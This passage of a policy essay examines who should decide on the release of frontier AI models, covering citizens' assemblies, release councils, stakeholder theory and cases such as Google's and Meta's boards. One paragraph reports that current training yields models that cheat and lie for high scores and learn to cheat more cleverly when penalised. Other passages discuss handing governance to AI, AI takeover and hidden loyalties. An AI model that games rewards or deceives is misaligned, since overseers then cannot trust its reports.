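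Anthropic's 2023 exercise, run with the Collective Intelligence Project, went further than the others because the company trained a model on the results. In some areas that model gave less biased answers than the one trained on Anthropic's own text. This is evidence that public input can improve a model, though it comes from one experiment in one country. Anthropic didn't take the same approach for the new Claude constitution it published in January 2026, which a small internal team wrote with input from the model and a few outside experts.

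The 2025 exercise was far larger but closer to a survey than an assembly, since participants talked to an AI system and not to each other. Landemore thinks OpenAI's programme never led to anything that matched the company's reach. DemocracyNext found that the companies chose the questions and did not have to follow the public's answers. Some exercises also left out people who knew little about AI, although a release would affect them too.

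Campaigners have tried to organise citizens' assemblies outside the AI companies. In February 2025 the French group Missions Publiques announced a coalition with Yale and Stanford to hold assemblies on AI, according to *World Citizen Assembly about AI Announcement*. In South Korea, a professor who sits on the president's AI strategy council has run a citizens' assembly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* presented it in 2026 among projects to improve public debate. Neither account mentions the assemblies having any power over a developer.

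Local governments have done more to involve the public in decisions about AI, but they have little influence over the release of powerful systems. DemocracyNext counts more than 150 examples of local AI governance, some of which involve residents in deciding how public services use AI. A city can refuse to let its schools use facial recognition, but it can't stop a company from releasing a frontier model. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* argues that the power to shape AI lies at the global level and that national rules mostly react to harm already done.

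### Could ordinary people judge a frontier model?

The usual objection is that people chosen by lot don't know enough. Supporters often reply with the case of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) tells how the mayor feared a plague and scientists argued in public on both sides. In 1976 the city set up a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards much like those scientists had recommended the year before at a conference in Asilomar, California. Biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, partly because its rules were clear.

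The case shows that non-specialists can understand a technical dispute well enough to set sensible conditions. They had unusual help, though, since the scientists had already paused some of their own work and drafted safeguards. AI researchers agree less on how to test a frontier model or make it safe.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues more narrowly that an assembly is well suited to deciding which values matter and how much risk a society should accept. An assembly can also judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It is a poor choice for finding out why a model broke into a computer system, because that takes specialists, speed and information that may be dangerous to share. The assembly could agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and leave them to act within those limits.

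An assembly might decide that nobody may release a model if testers put the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack above a certain figure. A regulator would apply the limit to each model, and the assembly would later check whether it had done so honestly. This is probably the best use of an assembly, but it gives the testers a good deal of power, because their judgement would settle the matter even when they disagreed about whether a model was above the limit.

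### Time and cost

The French assembly needed 27 days of meetings over several months, but Executive Order 14409 allows only up to 30 days to review a model. The three-month course for Frazier's Council would by itself exceed that limit. A standing assembly would avoid some of the delay, because members would train once and could then consider several models.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies, suggests panels could reconvene quickly and several juries could work in parallel. It cites ten European Citizens' Panels, which brought together about 2,000 people from across the European Union. These panels are good evidence that assemblies can work across borders and languages, but not that they can reach a decision in a month.

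DemocracyNext sees some delay as an advantage, since deliberation could slow development just enough to take safety into account. This argument is persuasive for a model that can safely wait, but less so for one that defenders urgently need. An assembly can avoid the problem by setting limits in advance, so that no release has to wait for it to meet.

An assembly of 184 people meeting for 27 days takes nearly 5,000 days of members' time, not counting experts and staff. Repeating this for every model would be expensive for a city but not for a frontier developer. Who pays matters more. A company that funds an assembly could threaten to withdraw the money. Paying years in advance, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, would prevent this. Landemore would have governments fund the later stages of her consultation and the United Nations convene the last one, so that the companies that started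 it don't end up controlling it.

### Tokenism and accountability

A developer could hold an assembly, praise it and then go ahead with its original plan. Frazier calls this risk "participation washing". Chwalisz asked in her speech whether an assembly commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever provide real oversight. Online formats make the problem worse. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam, who studied official platforms in the United States and Singapore, warn that many people can take part without influencing anything. In the same collection, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise projects that use AI to simulate citizens' opinions instead of asking them.

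Supporters answer that governments do act on what assemblies recommend. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that France's 150-member climate convention produced 149 proposals, more than 60% of which became policy. That figure comes from a campaigner and depends on whether proposals that the government weakened still count. Politicians also chose which proposals to adopt, and a developer under commercial pressure, given the same choice, would probably adopt the cheap ones.

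The obvious remedy is to make an assembly's decisions binding, but this raises the question of what gives the assembly its authority. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* accuses Landemore, who wants to replace elected politicians with citizens, of rescuing democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it". A voter who dislikes a senator's position on AI can vote for someone else, but has no way to remove a member of an assembly and will almost certainly never be drawn for one. An assembly on AI could, however, work alongside elections. A legislature could create it, define its powers and take them back, which would leave voters with indirect control. That answer is weaker for a global assembly, because there is no world legislature to supervise it.

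An assembly could also get binding power from inside a company. In a piece published by Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and John Tasioulas suggested that a citizens' assembly with members from around the world should replace OpenAI's appointed directors or sit alongside them. Their suggestion has become more interesting since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, because the nonprofit board's safety committee can now halt a release. Seats on that committee would give the public a direct part in the decision. OpenAI's directors choose the committee's members, so they would have to agree.

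## The case against any council

Supporters of a release council disagree about who should sit on it, but they all assume that a group of people should decide whether each powerful AI system goes into use. Critics reject this assumption for conflicting reasons. Some think a council would approve systems that nobody should build, and some think it would hold back systems that people need. Others distrust whoever controls releases, or expect AI to make better decisions than any committee.

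### Approving what nobody should build

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, named early signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while only 5% supported the current unregulated development.

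People who signed the statement could accept a release council for ordinary models but object that, for superintelligence, it would meet too late, after the developer has built the system. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". Critics of the industry make the same complaint about public consultations such as Anthropic's in 2023, which asked people how to adjust the technology but never whether to build it. These critics doubt that any country would vote to let AI systems build their own successors. They think giving the public a few council seats would only make the developer's decision look like a public one.

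A council's defenders can answer that approval could be required earlier, as in MIRI's draft treaty, which requires it before some training runs. They can also point out that the statement seems to need a council. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. If so, somebody has to judge whether the scientific consensus is broad enough and the public support strong enough. A survey of researchers and a referendum would help, but someone would still have to choose the researchers, word the question and set the required majority.

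The policy writer Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, objected instead that enforcing the prohibition would take a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power", according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He also couldn't see how existing research would continue if safety had to be proved first. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

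Neither side has settled who would enforce the prohibition, but the critics' complaint about consent is harder for councils to answer. A council could approve fifty models, each slightly more capable than the last, without voting on whether to build superintelligence. In Landemore's online consultation, people could at least say what AI should never do, though no developer would have to comply.

### Spreading ownership and access

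Other critics worry that a single body deciding on releases would give too much power to whoever controls it. In Forethought's plan for an international project, MacAskill says he thinks most of the benefit would come from a legal or practical monopoly on developing AGI and from limits that stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. If those limits failed, whoever controlled the project would still have the monopoly.

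The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an alternative that would leave development to one or more companies and spread their ownership around the world. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, described five elements:

- people and institutions in many countries can buy shares;
- investors have some protection against expropriation, meaning that a government takes their property;
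- the companies strengthen their own governance;
- they work within a government framework for responsible AI development, or in partnership with the government;
- countries add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, foreign governments could also invest in the companies, which would most likely be in the United States. A government with shares in an American developer would gain from the developer's success and so have less reason to sabotage it or build a rival. Bostrom considers this model robust because it relies on property rights, which courts and investors have long tested, whereas a new council would have no such record. He calls it "basically the status quo", or more exactly something the status quo partly resembles. He doesn't hold the idea with great conviction and developed it so that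 people could compare it with other options.

Share ownership spreads profits more reliably than control. If a developer were worth $1 trillion, someone with $1,000 of ordinary voting shares would have a billionth of the votes, and a government would need $50 billion to buy 5%. Even large investors may have little say. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and under the structure it had set out, its seven founders keep a majority of votes on general matters. People who can't afford shares would have no vote at all, although a release could harm them too.

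Bostrom's model leaves room for a council, because the government framework could require approval before release. This makes it more an alternative to Forethought's monopoly than to a national regulator. Bostrom also concedes that the model doesn't particularly address an AGI that tries to take over on its own initiative. He thinks this is true of every governance model, but a treaty that stops anyone from building such a system would address that risk.

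Advocates of openly released models would go further and distribute the systems themselves. Once the weights are public, no official or company can cut users off. When Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026, a customer with an open model on its own computers could have kept working. Even the best substitute would have been imperfect. *AI #174*, published during the shutdown, ranked GLM-5.2 as the best open model but found it expensive for its class and often a poor fit.

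Parekh (2026), in *AI*, similarly argues that billions of AI systems should work for eight billion people, so that one or two systems never run everything. Universal access could stop a small group from monopolising AI, but it would also give attackers the same tools as everyone else. An attacker needs to find only one hospital with unpatched software, while defenders have to protect every hospital.

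Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, analyses which forms of openness would be good for the world. A council could encourage developers to publish their safety methods while keeping the weights of the most dangerous models private. That would reduce the risk of misuse, but users whom the council wrongly refused would still have no other way to get access to those models. Giving several members a veto would make the council harder to capture, but it would not give those users an alternative.

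### What delay costs

Opponents of regulation often complain that a committee sees the harm it might prevent more clearly than the benefits it delays. If it approves a model that causes a disaster, people know whom to blame, but if it delays a model that would have helped chemists find a drug, the patients may never learn what they missed. Committee members therefore have a reason to refuse too often.

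The American interventions of 2026 gave these critics some evidence. *AI #171* described Executive Order 14409 as the start of a "prior restraint era", in which the government intervenes before publication. The order was officially voluntary, however, and *AI #171* cautiously welcomed it. A month later, *AI #175* complained that officials could now order a model taken down on 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding. One customer sued to regain access to Fable.

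Delay can also harm security, even though security is the reason governments usually give for it. In October 2026, frontier models found serious flaws in some of the internet's core software, and companies rushed to repair them. Withholding such a model from defenders could leave flaws unrepaired for longer. But Parekh observed in November that AI was finding flaws faster than people could fix them. Where that is the case, a short delay in public release could help defenders, as long as they get the model first.

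An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the cost of delay against the cost of a harmful release. Suppose a new model is worth $100 million a day to its users, so a 30-day review costs them $3 billion. Suppose also that one model in a hundred would cause $1 trillion of damage, and that the review catches half of these harmful models. On average, the review prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, of damage per model, which is more than the delay costs.

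But the review might also block one safe model in twenty. If each blocked model would have been worth $50 billion over its lifetime, these mistakes would cost about another $2.5 billion per model reviewed, and the review would do more harm than good. Better tests that caught 80% of the dangerous models would prevent $8 billion of damage and make the review worthwhile again. So the case for a council depends heavily on how good its tests are.

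Review may also favour large companies. Lawyers and evaluators are a heavier expense for a start-up than for OpenAI, and a start-up has less to bargain with. *AI #175* noted that OpenAI was talking about giving away 5% of the company while GPT-5.6 awaited the government's verdict, and called this "tribute". A small competitor could hardly offer anything worth as much.

In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Bate draws on the Covid pandemic to argue that expert bodies acted on worst-case models, dismissed dissent and rarely admitted mistakes, and that institutions seldom give up emergency powers. His opinion piece relies on one analogy, and his point about overconfidence could equally apply to companies that rush a model out. Still, his argument is a good reason to give any council's emergency powers an expiry date.

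Defenders of a council can reduce the harm from delay with deadlines, exemptions for weaker models, and staged release. Some people who dislike heavy regulation already accept staged release. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, written after Anthropic announced Mythos, Ball feared that policymakers would panic and overregulate. But he also thought that markets often handle catastrophic risks badly, and he noted that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, favoured some form of staggered release for models like Mythos. None of these remedies removes council members' incentive to refuse release. Even if a council published estimates of the harm each delay caused, a disaster would still get more press coverage than a drug that arrived late.

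### Letting AI systems decide

The most radical critics doubt that humans should keep making such decisions at all. Scott Alexander, an essayist with a large following in Silicon Valley, defended a version of this view in *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. He finds *handoverism* plausible. This is the view that people should put their own interests first, and may serve them best by putting well-aligned AI systems in control. Well-aligned systems reliably want what the people they serve want. He rejects *successionism*, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth whatever happens to people.

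Alexander sees the state as a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. If machines could do this better than politicians, he sees no more reason to keep politicians than to keep human rubbish collectors. Parekh lists his five visions of a handover, from weakest to strongest: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

Alexander's Kemalist AI argues against dividing command among office holders. Today a president who wants to become a dictator needs workers to keep the economy going and soldiers to obey orders, and both can refuse. AI could replace both. If the president alone commanded an army of AI systems, he could stage a coup whenever he liked. If every order also needed the approval of the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, these few people could conspire to rule together. Requiring 51% of voters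 to approve each order would prevent this, but Alexander doubts anyone would set up such a system. He would instead build AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself and refuse to take part in a coup.

The later visions give AI more to do. In President Claude, voters could elect an honest and capable AI system as president. In Parliament of Angels, each citizen trains an AI representative on their political views. The representative negotiates with everyone else's and votes as the citizen would with more knowledge and time, though the citizen can override it. This would give everybody a seat, which no human council can do. Alexander appears to favour the vision called God, according to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). In this vision, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they could ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

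Alexander's warning about conspiracy applies to some councils more than others. The members of Forethought's council, who would decide whom AGI obeys, could do far more harm by conspiring than members who can only refuse a release, because a power to refuse can't be used to command an army. But Alexander's loyal soldiers don't remove the problem either. Someone has to train them, define loyalty to democracy and check that the training worked. Whoever does that could build in a hidden loyalty, so this work would need outside control as much as any release does.

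His proposal is more cautious about the near future than it first appears. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* notes that he still supports working for a global pause in AI development, though he doubts it will happen.

The heads of the AI companies joined the argument in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters compared this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once the cars are shown to be statistically safer. Mills also quoted Amodei as wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though Amodei had said that people should stay in charge in many other cases even if they make worse decisions. Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang,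 had publicly defended human control.

Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will "absurd". According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He said people should not trade self-determination for efficiency, even if an autocrat decided faster or better. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that he distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which his view was "mixed". He would accept limits on letting AI build its successors too autonomously.

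The distinction between performing a task and governing is hard to apply to a release council. An AI system that summarises safety tests is performing a task. If it also recommends a verdict, and the members always follow the recommendation because they can't check it, the system governs even though humans cast the votes.

Ball thinks control could pass to AI in this gradual way. In *The Silent Consensus* he imagines companies that let AI systems negotiate, invest and manage because human involvement slows them down. Each step makes sense to the company that takes it, but together they leave people without effective authority. Ball rejects this outcome because a person's right to choose a path in life doesn't depend on being the cleverest. He keeps his standing as a citizen when a neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why that should change when a machine does. But he admits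 that it is hard to describe how people would stay in charge alongside far more intelligent machines.

Teslo objects that most of humanity has never agreed to a handover. One AI developer told her he would prefer a different outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, doubts that perfect alignment is possible. He sees every person, group and AI system as a coalition of conflicting wills, so no single authority could serve all of them, and a permanent settlement would create permanent losers. His argument also supports keeping decisions open to challenge, which a council can do if its members change and it can reverse its rulings.

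The word "aligned" raises a more immediate difficulty. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. Christiano sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee but was speaking for himself.

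Before handing over control to an AI system, people would have to decide that it was aligned well enough. This would be the most important release decision ever made, and Alexander's argument gives no reason to leave it to one company. But if a system passed every test for decades and kept making better decisions than the council, Ball and Amodei would still want humans to decide. They would have to accept the deaths that worse decisions caused, and neither has said how many deaths would be too many.

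## Which groups must be included, and who chooses them

The people who choose a council's first members often have an interest in what it decides. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees of its Trust, and OpenAI's directors choose the members of their own safety committee. A developer that picks its council's members can influence the council's decisions through that choice alone.

Suppose 100 people are qualified to judge a model and, after reading the evidence, 60 would approve its release and 40 would refuse. A council of ten drawn at random from them would have six approvers on average, and if release needed seven votes, the council would block it about three times in five. A developer that knew the candidates' leanings could appoint ten of the 60, and the model would pass unanimously even if every member were honest, expert and free to vote as they liked.

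Even if the developer doesn't choose the council, somebody must decide who does. Somebody has to determine who can vote for an elected council, or whose names go into the lottery for one chosen at random. A vote on who may vote would itself need voters, and so on without end. As the philosopher Robert Goodin writes in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), "Until we have an electorate we cannot have an election." Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. According to Arrhenius, in *Democratic Boundary Problem*, political theorists wrote very little about it until Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan took it up in the 1980s.

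A council's founders therefore need a test for which groups to include that doesn't depend on an earlier vote. Political philosophy and business research offer several such tests, which produce different lists of groups for the same AI system.

Take a new model that can find thousands of unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks for many of them. The council must choose between releasing it to everybody now and giving it only to vetted defenders for the first 90 days. At least five groups have something to gain or lose:

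- defenders, meaning the security teams of banks, power companies and software makers;
- open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, who look after free code that those companies build into their products and who would have to write many of the repairs;
- hospitals, which often run old software that they can't replace quickly;
- foreign users, who depend on the same code but may not be on the list of vetted defenders;
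- future people, who will inherit any lasting damage.

The foreign users' worry is realistic, since OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners that the American government had vetted.

### Everybody whom the decision might affect

The all-affected principle would give everyone affected by a decision a say in it. Many people find it attractive because it is simple, as Fung and Gray (2024) note in *The All-Affected Principle*. In a 2007 essay, Goodin showed how broadly the principle applies.

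The founders have to settle who votes before they know the outcome, so they can't use the obvious reading of the principle, which gives a vote to the people whom the decision actually affects. On that reading, a hospital in Peru should have had a vote if the council releases the model and an attacker uses it to shut the hospital down, but may have had no claim to one if the council holds the model back and the attack never happens. Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everybody whom any possible outcome might affect, which on most important questions means nearly everyone in the world.

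Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepted that conclusion. He argued that ideally there would be no limit on who gets a vote, but there should still be limits on what they may vote about. A release council on these lines would represent everybody but have a narrow remit. For example, it could delay the flaw-finding model but couldn't tell maintainers which programs to work on.

All five groups pass this test, but so does everyone else, so it gives little help to someone who has twelve seats to fill. It does rule out the common shortcut of using national borders to decide who is included. Goodin observes in *Proximity Principle Adieu* that even the name "boundary problem" suggests lines on a map. Software flaws don't follow those lines. A hospital in Nairobi that runs the same program as one in Chicago has the same reason to want a hearing.

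The narrower *all-subjected principle* gives votes only to people who must obey the decision. Under it, the council would answer mainly to the developer, whose model it can block, and perhaps to customers whose access it restricts. A hospital that suffers an attack would have no claim to a vote, because the council never ordered it to do anything. That seems wrong for a body meant to protect third parties. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), Goodin and Arrhenius work out the most credible version of the principle and still find serious difficulties. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as one part of the all-affected principle.

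### A say in proportion to the stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. This rule gives a vote to everyone who has a stake and to no one else. They measure a stake by how much a person's flourishing would differ between the available options. Money counts only as far as it contributes to flourishing, and strong feelings don't earn anyone extra votes. Equal voting is right when stakes are roughly equal, as they plausibly are in a national election.

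They support the rule partly with a theorem. Let *I* be a number for how well a person's interests fare under an option, and let *f* be a function that gives less value to each further gain the better off the person already is. When the council chooses between options *x* and *y*, person *i* gets a voting weight of

|*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|.

If everyone votes according to their own interests, the option with the larger total of *f*(*I*) across everybody always wins. Each person's vote has a weight equal to what they gain or lose from *x*, so *x* wins only if the total gains are larger than the total losses. Because this puts the options on a single numerical scale, the voters also can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as they can under ordinary majority rule.

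In an invented example, three voters work for security companies, and immediate release would move each of them from 100 to 110.25 on the scale of interests. Two other voters are patients at small hospitals, and release would move each of them from 9 to 4. With one vote each, release wins by three to two. If *f* is the square root, each employee's vote has a weight of 10.5 − 10 = 0.5, and each patient's has a weight of 3 − 2 = 1. The patients then win by 2 to 1.5, even though the employees' total gain is about three times the patients' total loss.

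If *f* gave every unit the same value, the employees would win easily. So nobody can measure stakes without first deciding how much priority the worst-off deserve. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and say the measure must come from a theory of social justice. Much of a council's argument would therefore shift from the vote to the weights, and a developer would have strong reason to lobby over them.

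Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a stake measures how much a decision matters to people, not which way they lean, so founders who can measure stakes well may still not know the right answer and still need a vote. Founders can tell in advance that hospitals have a lot to lose or gain from a flaw-finding model, but it is harder to tell what hospitals want. A hospital with a good security team might want the model tomorrow, while one that can't patch its scanners might want as long a delay as possible.

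The weights also have to change with the question. Hospitals may have a large stake in whether the public gets the model at the same time as defenders, and almost none in whether the defenders' head start is 60 or 90 days. A council with fixed seats can't adjust for this. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their principle as a guide rather than an exact formula, so a council could follow it loosely by giving hospitals two seats on cybersecurity cases and none on a model that only writes music.

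Their approach has several further consequences for a council.

Experts should try to persuade the voters but get no extra votes, because knowing how an attack works doesn't give anyone the right to speak for the people it would hurt. This rule conflicts with the usual design, in which independent specialists hold most of the seats. Defenders of that design have to argue that the members have much the same interests and differ mainly in what they know. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think extra votes for the better informed may be acceptable only in that situation.

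People who can't represent themselves keep their share of power, and a trustee uses it for them. Future people are the obvious case, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have the whole electorate represent them instead of a separate guardian. They think a system that assumes today's voters don't care about the future would be insulting and might make the assumption come true. Their approach suits a national election better than a council of twelve, whose members have constituencies to please. A council would probably need to make representing future people part of every member's mandate or one member's only job.

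A member can also have a vote that never affects the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a voter with one vote facing three others with two votes each. A majority is four of the seven votes. Any two of the larger members have that many, but the small member and one larger member have only three. A guardian for future people who held that single vote could never change a result by voting.

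Being able to stop using a model doesn't replace a vote on its release, because the model can also harm people who don't use it. A hospital, for example, can be attacked with a model it has never used.

In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare proportional weights with an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. On a council, each constituency might have 100 points a year to spread over all the models under review. Hospitals could save all of theirs for a flaw-finding model. Nobody would have to measure each group's stakes, but a group facing several dangerous models in one year would run out of points.

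### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Managers face the related question of whom they need to listen to. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) answers it with three attributes. A group has *power* if it can get the company to do something the company otherwise wouldn't. It has *legitimacy* if others regard its claim as proper. It has *urgency* if the claim is important to the group and can't wait. The more of these attributes managers think a group has, the more attention they give it.

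A group with power, legitimacy and urgency gets attention at once. A group with legitimacy and urgency but no power depends on somebody stronger to take up its case. Maintainers who face thousands of reports about flaws in their code are in that position. A group with power and urgency but no legitimacy is dangerous. Criminal hackers fit that description well. A developer has to pay close attention to them, but no one would give them a vote, so the need to pay attention to a group can't be the test for giving it a seat.

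The theory describes whom managers notice, not whom they ought to include. A developer that used it to fill a council would invite its investors, its largest customers and the government, and would leave out the groups that can't hurt it, which are often the ones that most need a seat. Urgency is also a doubtful ground for membership, since it is more a reason to hear a claim soon than to give it weight.

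The table applies the three tests to the flaw-finding model.

| Group | All-affected principle | Proportional stakes | Power, legitimacy and urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | In | Large stake, since a head start lets them repair flaws before attackers learn of them | In; they have all three |
| Open-source maintainers | In | Very large stake for each person, though they are few | Easy to overlook, because they have little power |
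| Hospitals | In | Very large stake, because patients may die | Large chains may get a hearing; small hospitals depend on others |
| Foreign users | In | As large as that of users at home, or larger if they get no early access | Usually out, unless their governments press the developer |
| Future people | In | Small if companies soon fix the flaws, large if the developer publishes the weights or the damage lasts | Out; they have a legitimate claim but can't press it |

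Each test seems best suited to a different purpose. The all-affected principle is a good basis for the right to submit evidence and receive reasons for the decision, which a council can extend to anyone. Proportionality is a better guide to who should hold the few voting seats. The managers' test is most useful in reverse, to identify groups with a large stake and little power, because a developer is most likely to forget them.

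### From tests to a seating plan

Founders could turn these ideas into a procedure with five steps.

1. They list the harms and benefits of each option, including the option of withholding the model. For the flaw-finding model, the list would include attacks, faster repairs, maintainers' extra work and the loss to anyone who waits. The list should be open to public comment, because a harm that nobody writes down will have no representative.
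2. They name who bears each item, how badly and for how long. Groups whose interests nearly coincide can share a seat. Hospitals and water companies, for example, both run old systems and both need time to patch.
3. They find someone who can credibly speak for each group. Good signs are that members of the group chose the person, can replace the person and would hear about the vote. For maintainers, this might be a foundation that supports their projects. A security company that sells them tools would be a poor choice, since it profits from the flaws. Where no organisation exists, a lottery among people in the group is the fairest substitute.
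4. They publish the groups they left out, with a reason for each. "Foreign hospitals: same interests as domestic hospitals, which have a seat" is a reason that a foreign hospital can dispute.
5. They let excluded groups challenge the list before the council first votes. The sitting members shouldn't hear these challenges, because a new seat would dilute their own votes. A court could do it, or a separate panel drawn by lot, with a deadline of a week or two.

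This doesn't solve the boundary problem, since somebody still has to write the first list. But it makes the founders' choices visible and open to correction, unlike a private appointment process. It would also take time, and groups with good lawyers would bring the most challenges. To limit both problems, the founders could settle the seating plan once for each type of risk instead of reopening it for every model.

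A single council also doesn't have to include every group. An article in Just Security proposed a "third way" between states and companies, in which independent oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users would act as counterweights. According to the article, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee doesn't publish its decisions and didn't stop the company from adding mental health features to its chatbot, despite calls for caution. Several bodies could hear from more groups than one council can seat, but only a body whose consent the developer needs could stop a release.

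### Five ways to appoint members

The developer can appoint members quickly and knows who understands the technology. But this method has the selection problem described above, and members who want a second term have a reason to avoid angering the company.

Sitting members can choose their successors, as Anthropic's trustees do in consultation with the company. This protects an established council from pressure, but it also preserves the founders' mistakes, because people tend to choose others like themselves. If the first twelve members include no maintainer, perhaps none of them will notice the omission.

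Outside bodies can nominate members. An association of hospitals might fill one seat, a maintainers' foundation another, and consumer groups from several continents a third. Somebody must still pick the nominating bodies, but a developer that wanted a friendly majority would have to influence many organisations instead of one list. Outside nomination also provides members who answer to the people with the stake, as the tests require. The main danger is that an organisation's leaders care more about its position than about its members, and that large organisations crowd out groups with no organisation to represent them.

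Election gives the clearest authority if there is a natural electorate. Maintainers of widely used software could plausibly elect someone, because public records show who contributes to which project. Software users in general are too loosely defined a group to do so, and a developer could use its own product to campaign among its users. Turnout would also affect whose interests prevail. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider a 40% minority with high stakes facing a 60% majority with low stakes. If the whole minority votes, it wins when fewer than two thirds of the majority vote. Abstention by people who hardly care can therefore bring the result closer to that of a vote weighted by stakes, but abstention does harm when those who abstain have a lot to lose.

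Choosing members by lot prevents a developer from packing the council, but a small draw can easily leave out a small group. If maintainers were one person in a thousand, a random council of twelve would include one only about 1.2% of the time. A separate draw for each group would solve this, but it requires deciding in advance which groups count.

A mix of seats reserved for groups and seats filled by lottery seems the most defensible. Small groups with a large stake could fill their seats through nominating bodies or elections, and the developer could present its case without voting. No appointing party should control enough seats to pass or block a decision alone.

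### Google's eight advisers

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019 to advise it on issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The company picked eight members: the behavioural economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the computer scientists Joanna Bryson and De Kai, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

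Google's employees led the objections. More than 2,000 signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender rights, gay rights and immigration. Gibbens's appointment also angered people who opposed Google's military work, a year after a Pentagon project had caused a revolt at the company. Acquisti withdrew from the council. Google dissolved it in early April, little more than a week after the announcement and before it had met. Schuett and colleagues attribute the failure to resistance over "disputable members".

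The members were mostly distinguished, but Google had chosen each of them as an individual. Nobody outside the company had nominated them, and no member spoke for a group. Google's staff, who had the power and the motive to wreck the project, had no seat and no formal way to object, so they petitioned. If Google had published its shortlist with reasons and invited challenges, it would probably have discovered the problem before the launch.

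It is harder to say whether James belonged on the council. Her critics thought that a person who opposed legal protection for a minority shouldn't advise on how AI treats that minority. A defender could answer that AI also affects the many conservative Americans, who have little reason to trust a council without them. A challenge procedure based on stakes would separate these complaints. The first step would be to check whether transgender people and migrants had anyone to speak for them, and to add a seat if they didn't. The second would be to consider whether to remove another member. This procedure wouldn't help if the members then refused to serve together.

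A council can fail even if its members are well chosen. Axon's ethics board lasted three years. Nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them. They were evidently independent enough to protest, but they couldn't make Axon consult them first.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-documented council at a technology company. Meta chose the four original co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the rest of the first 20 members, whom it announced in May 2020. The Board has since selected new members itself, and the trustees of a fund that Meta pays into in advance formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms.

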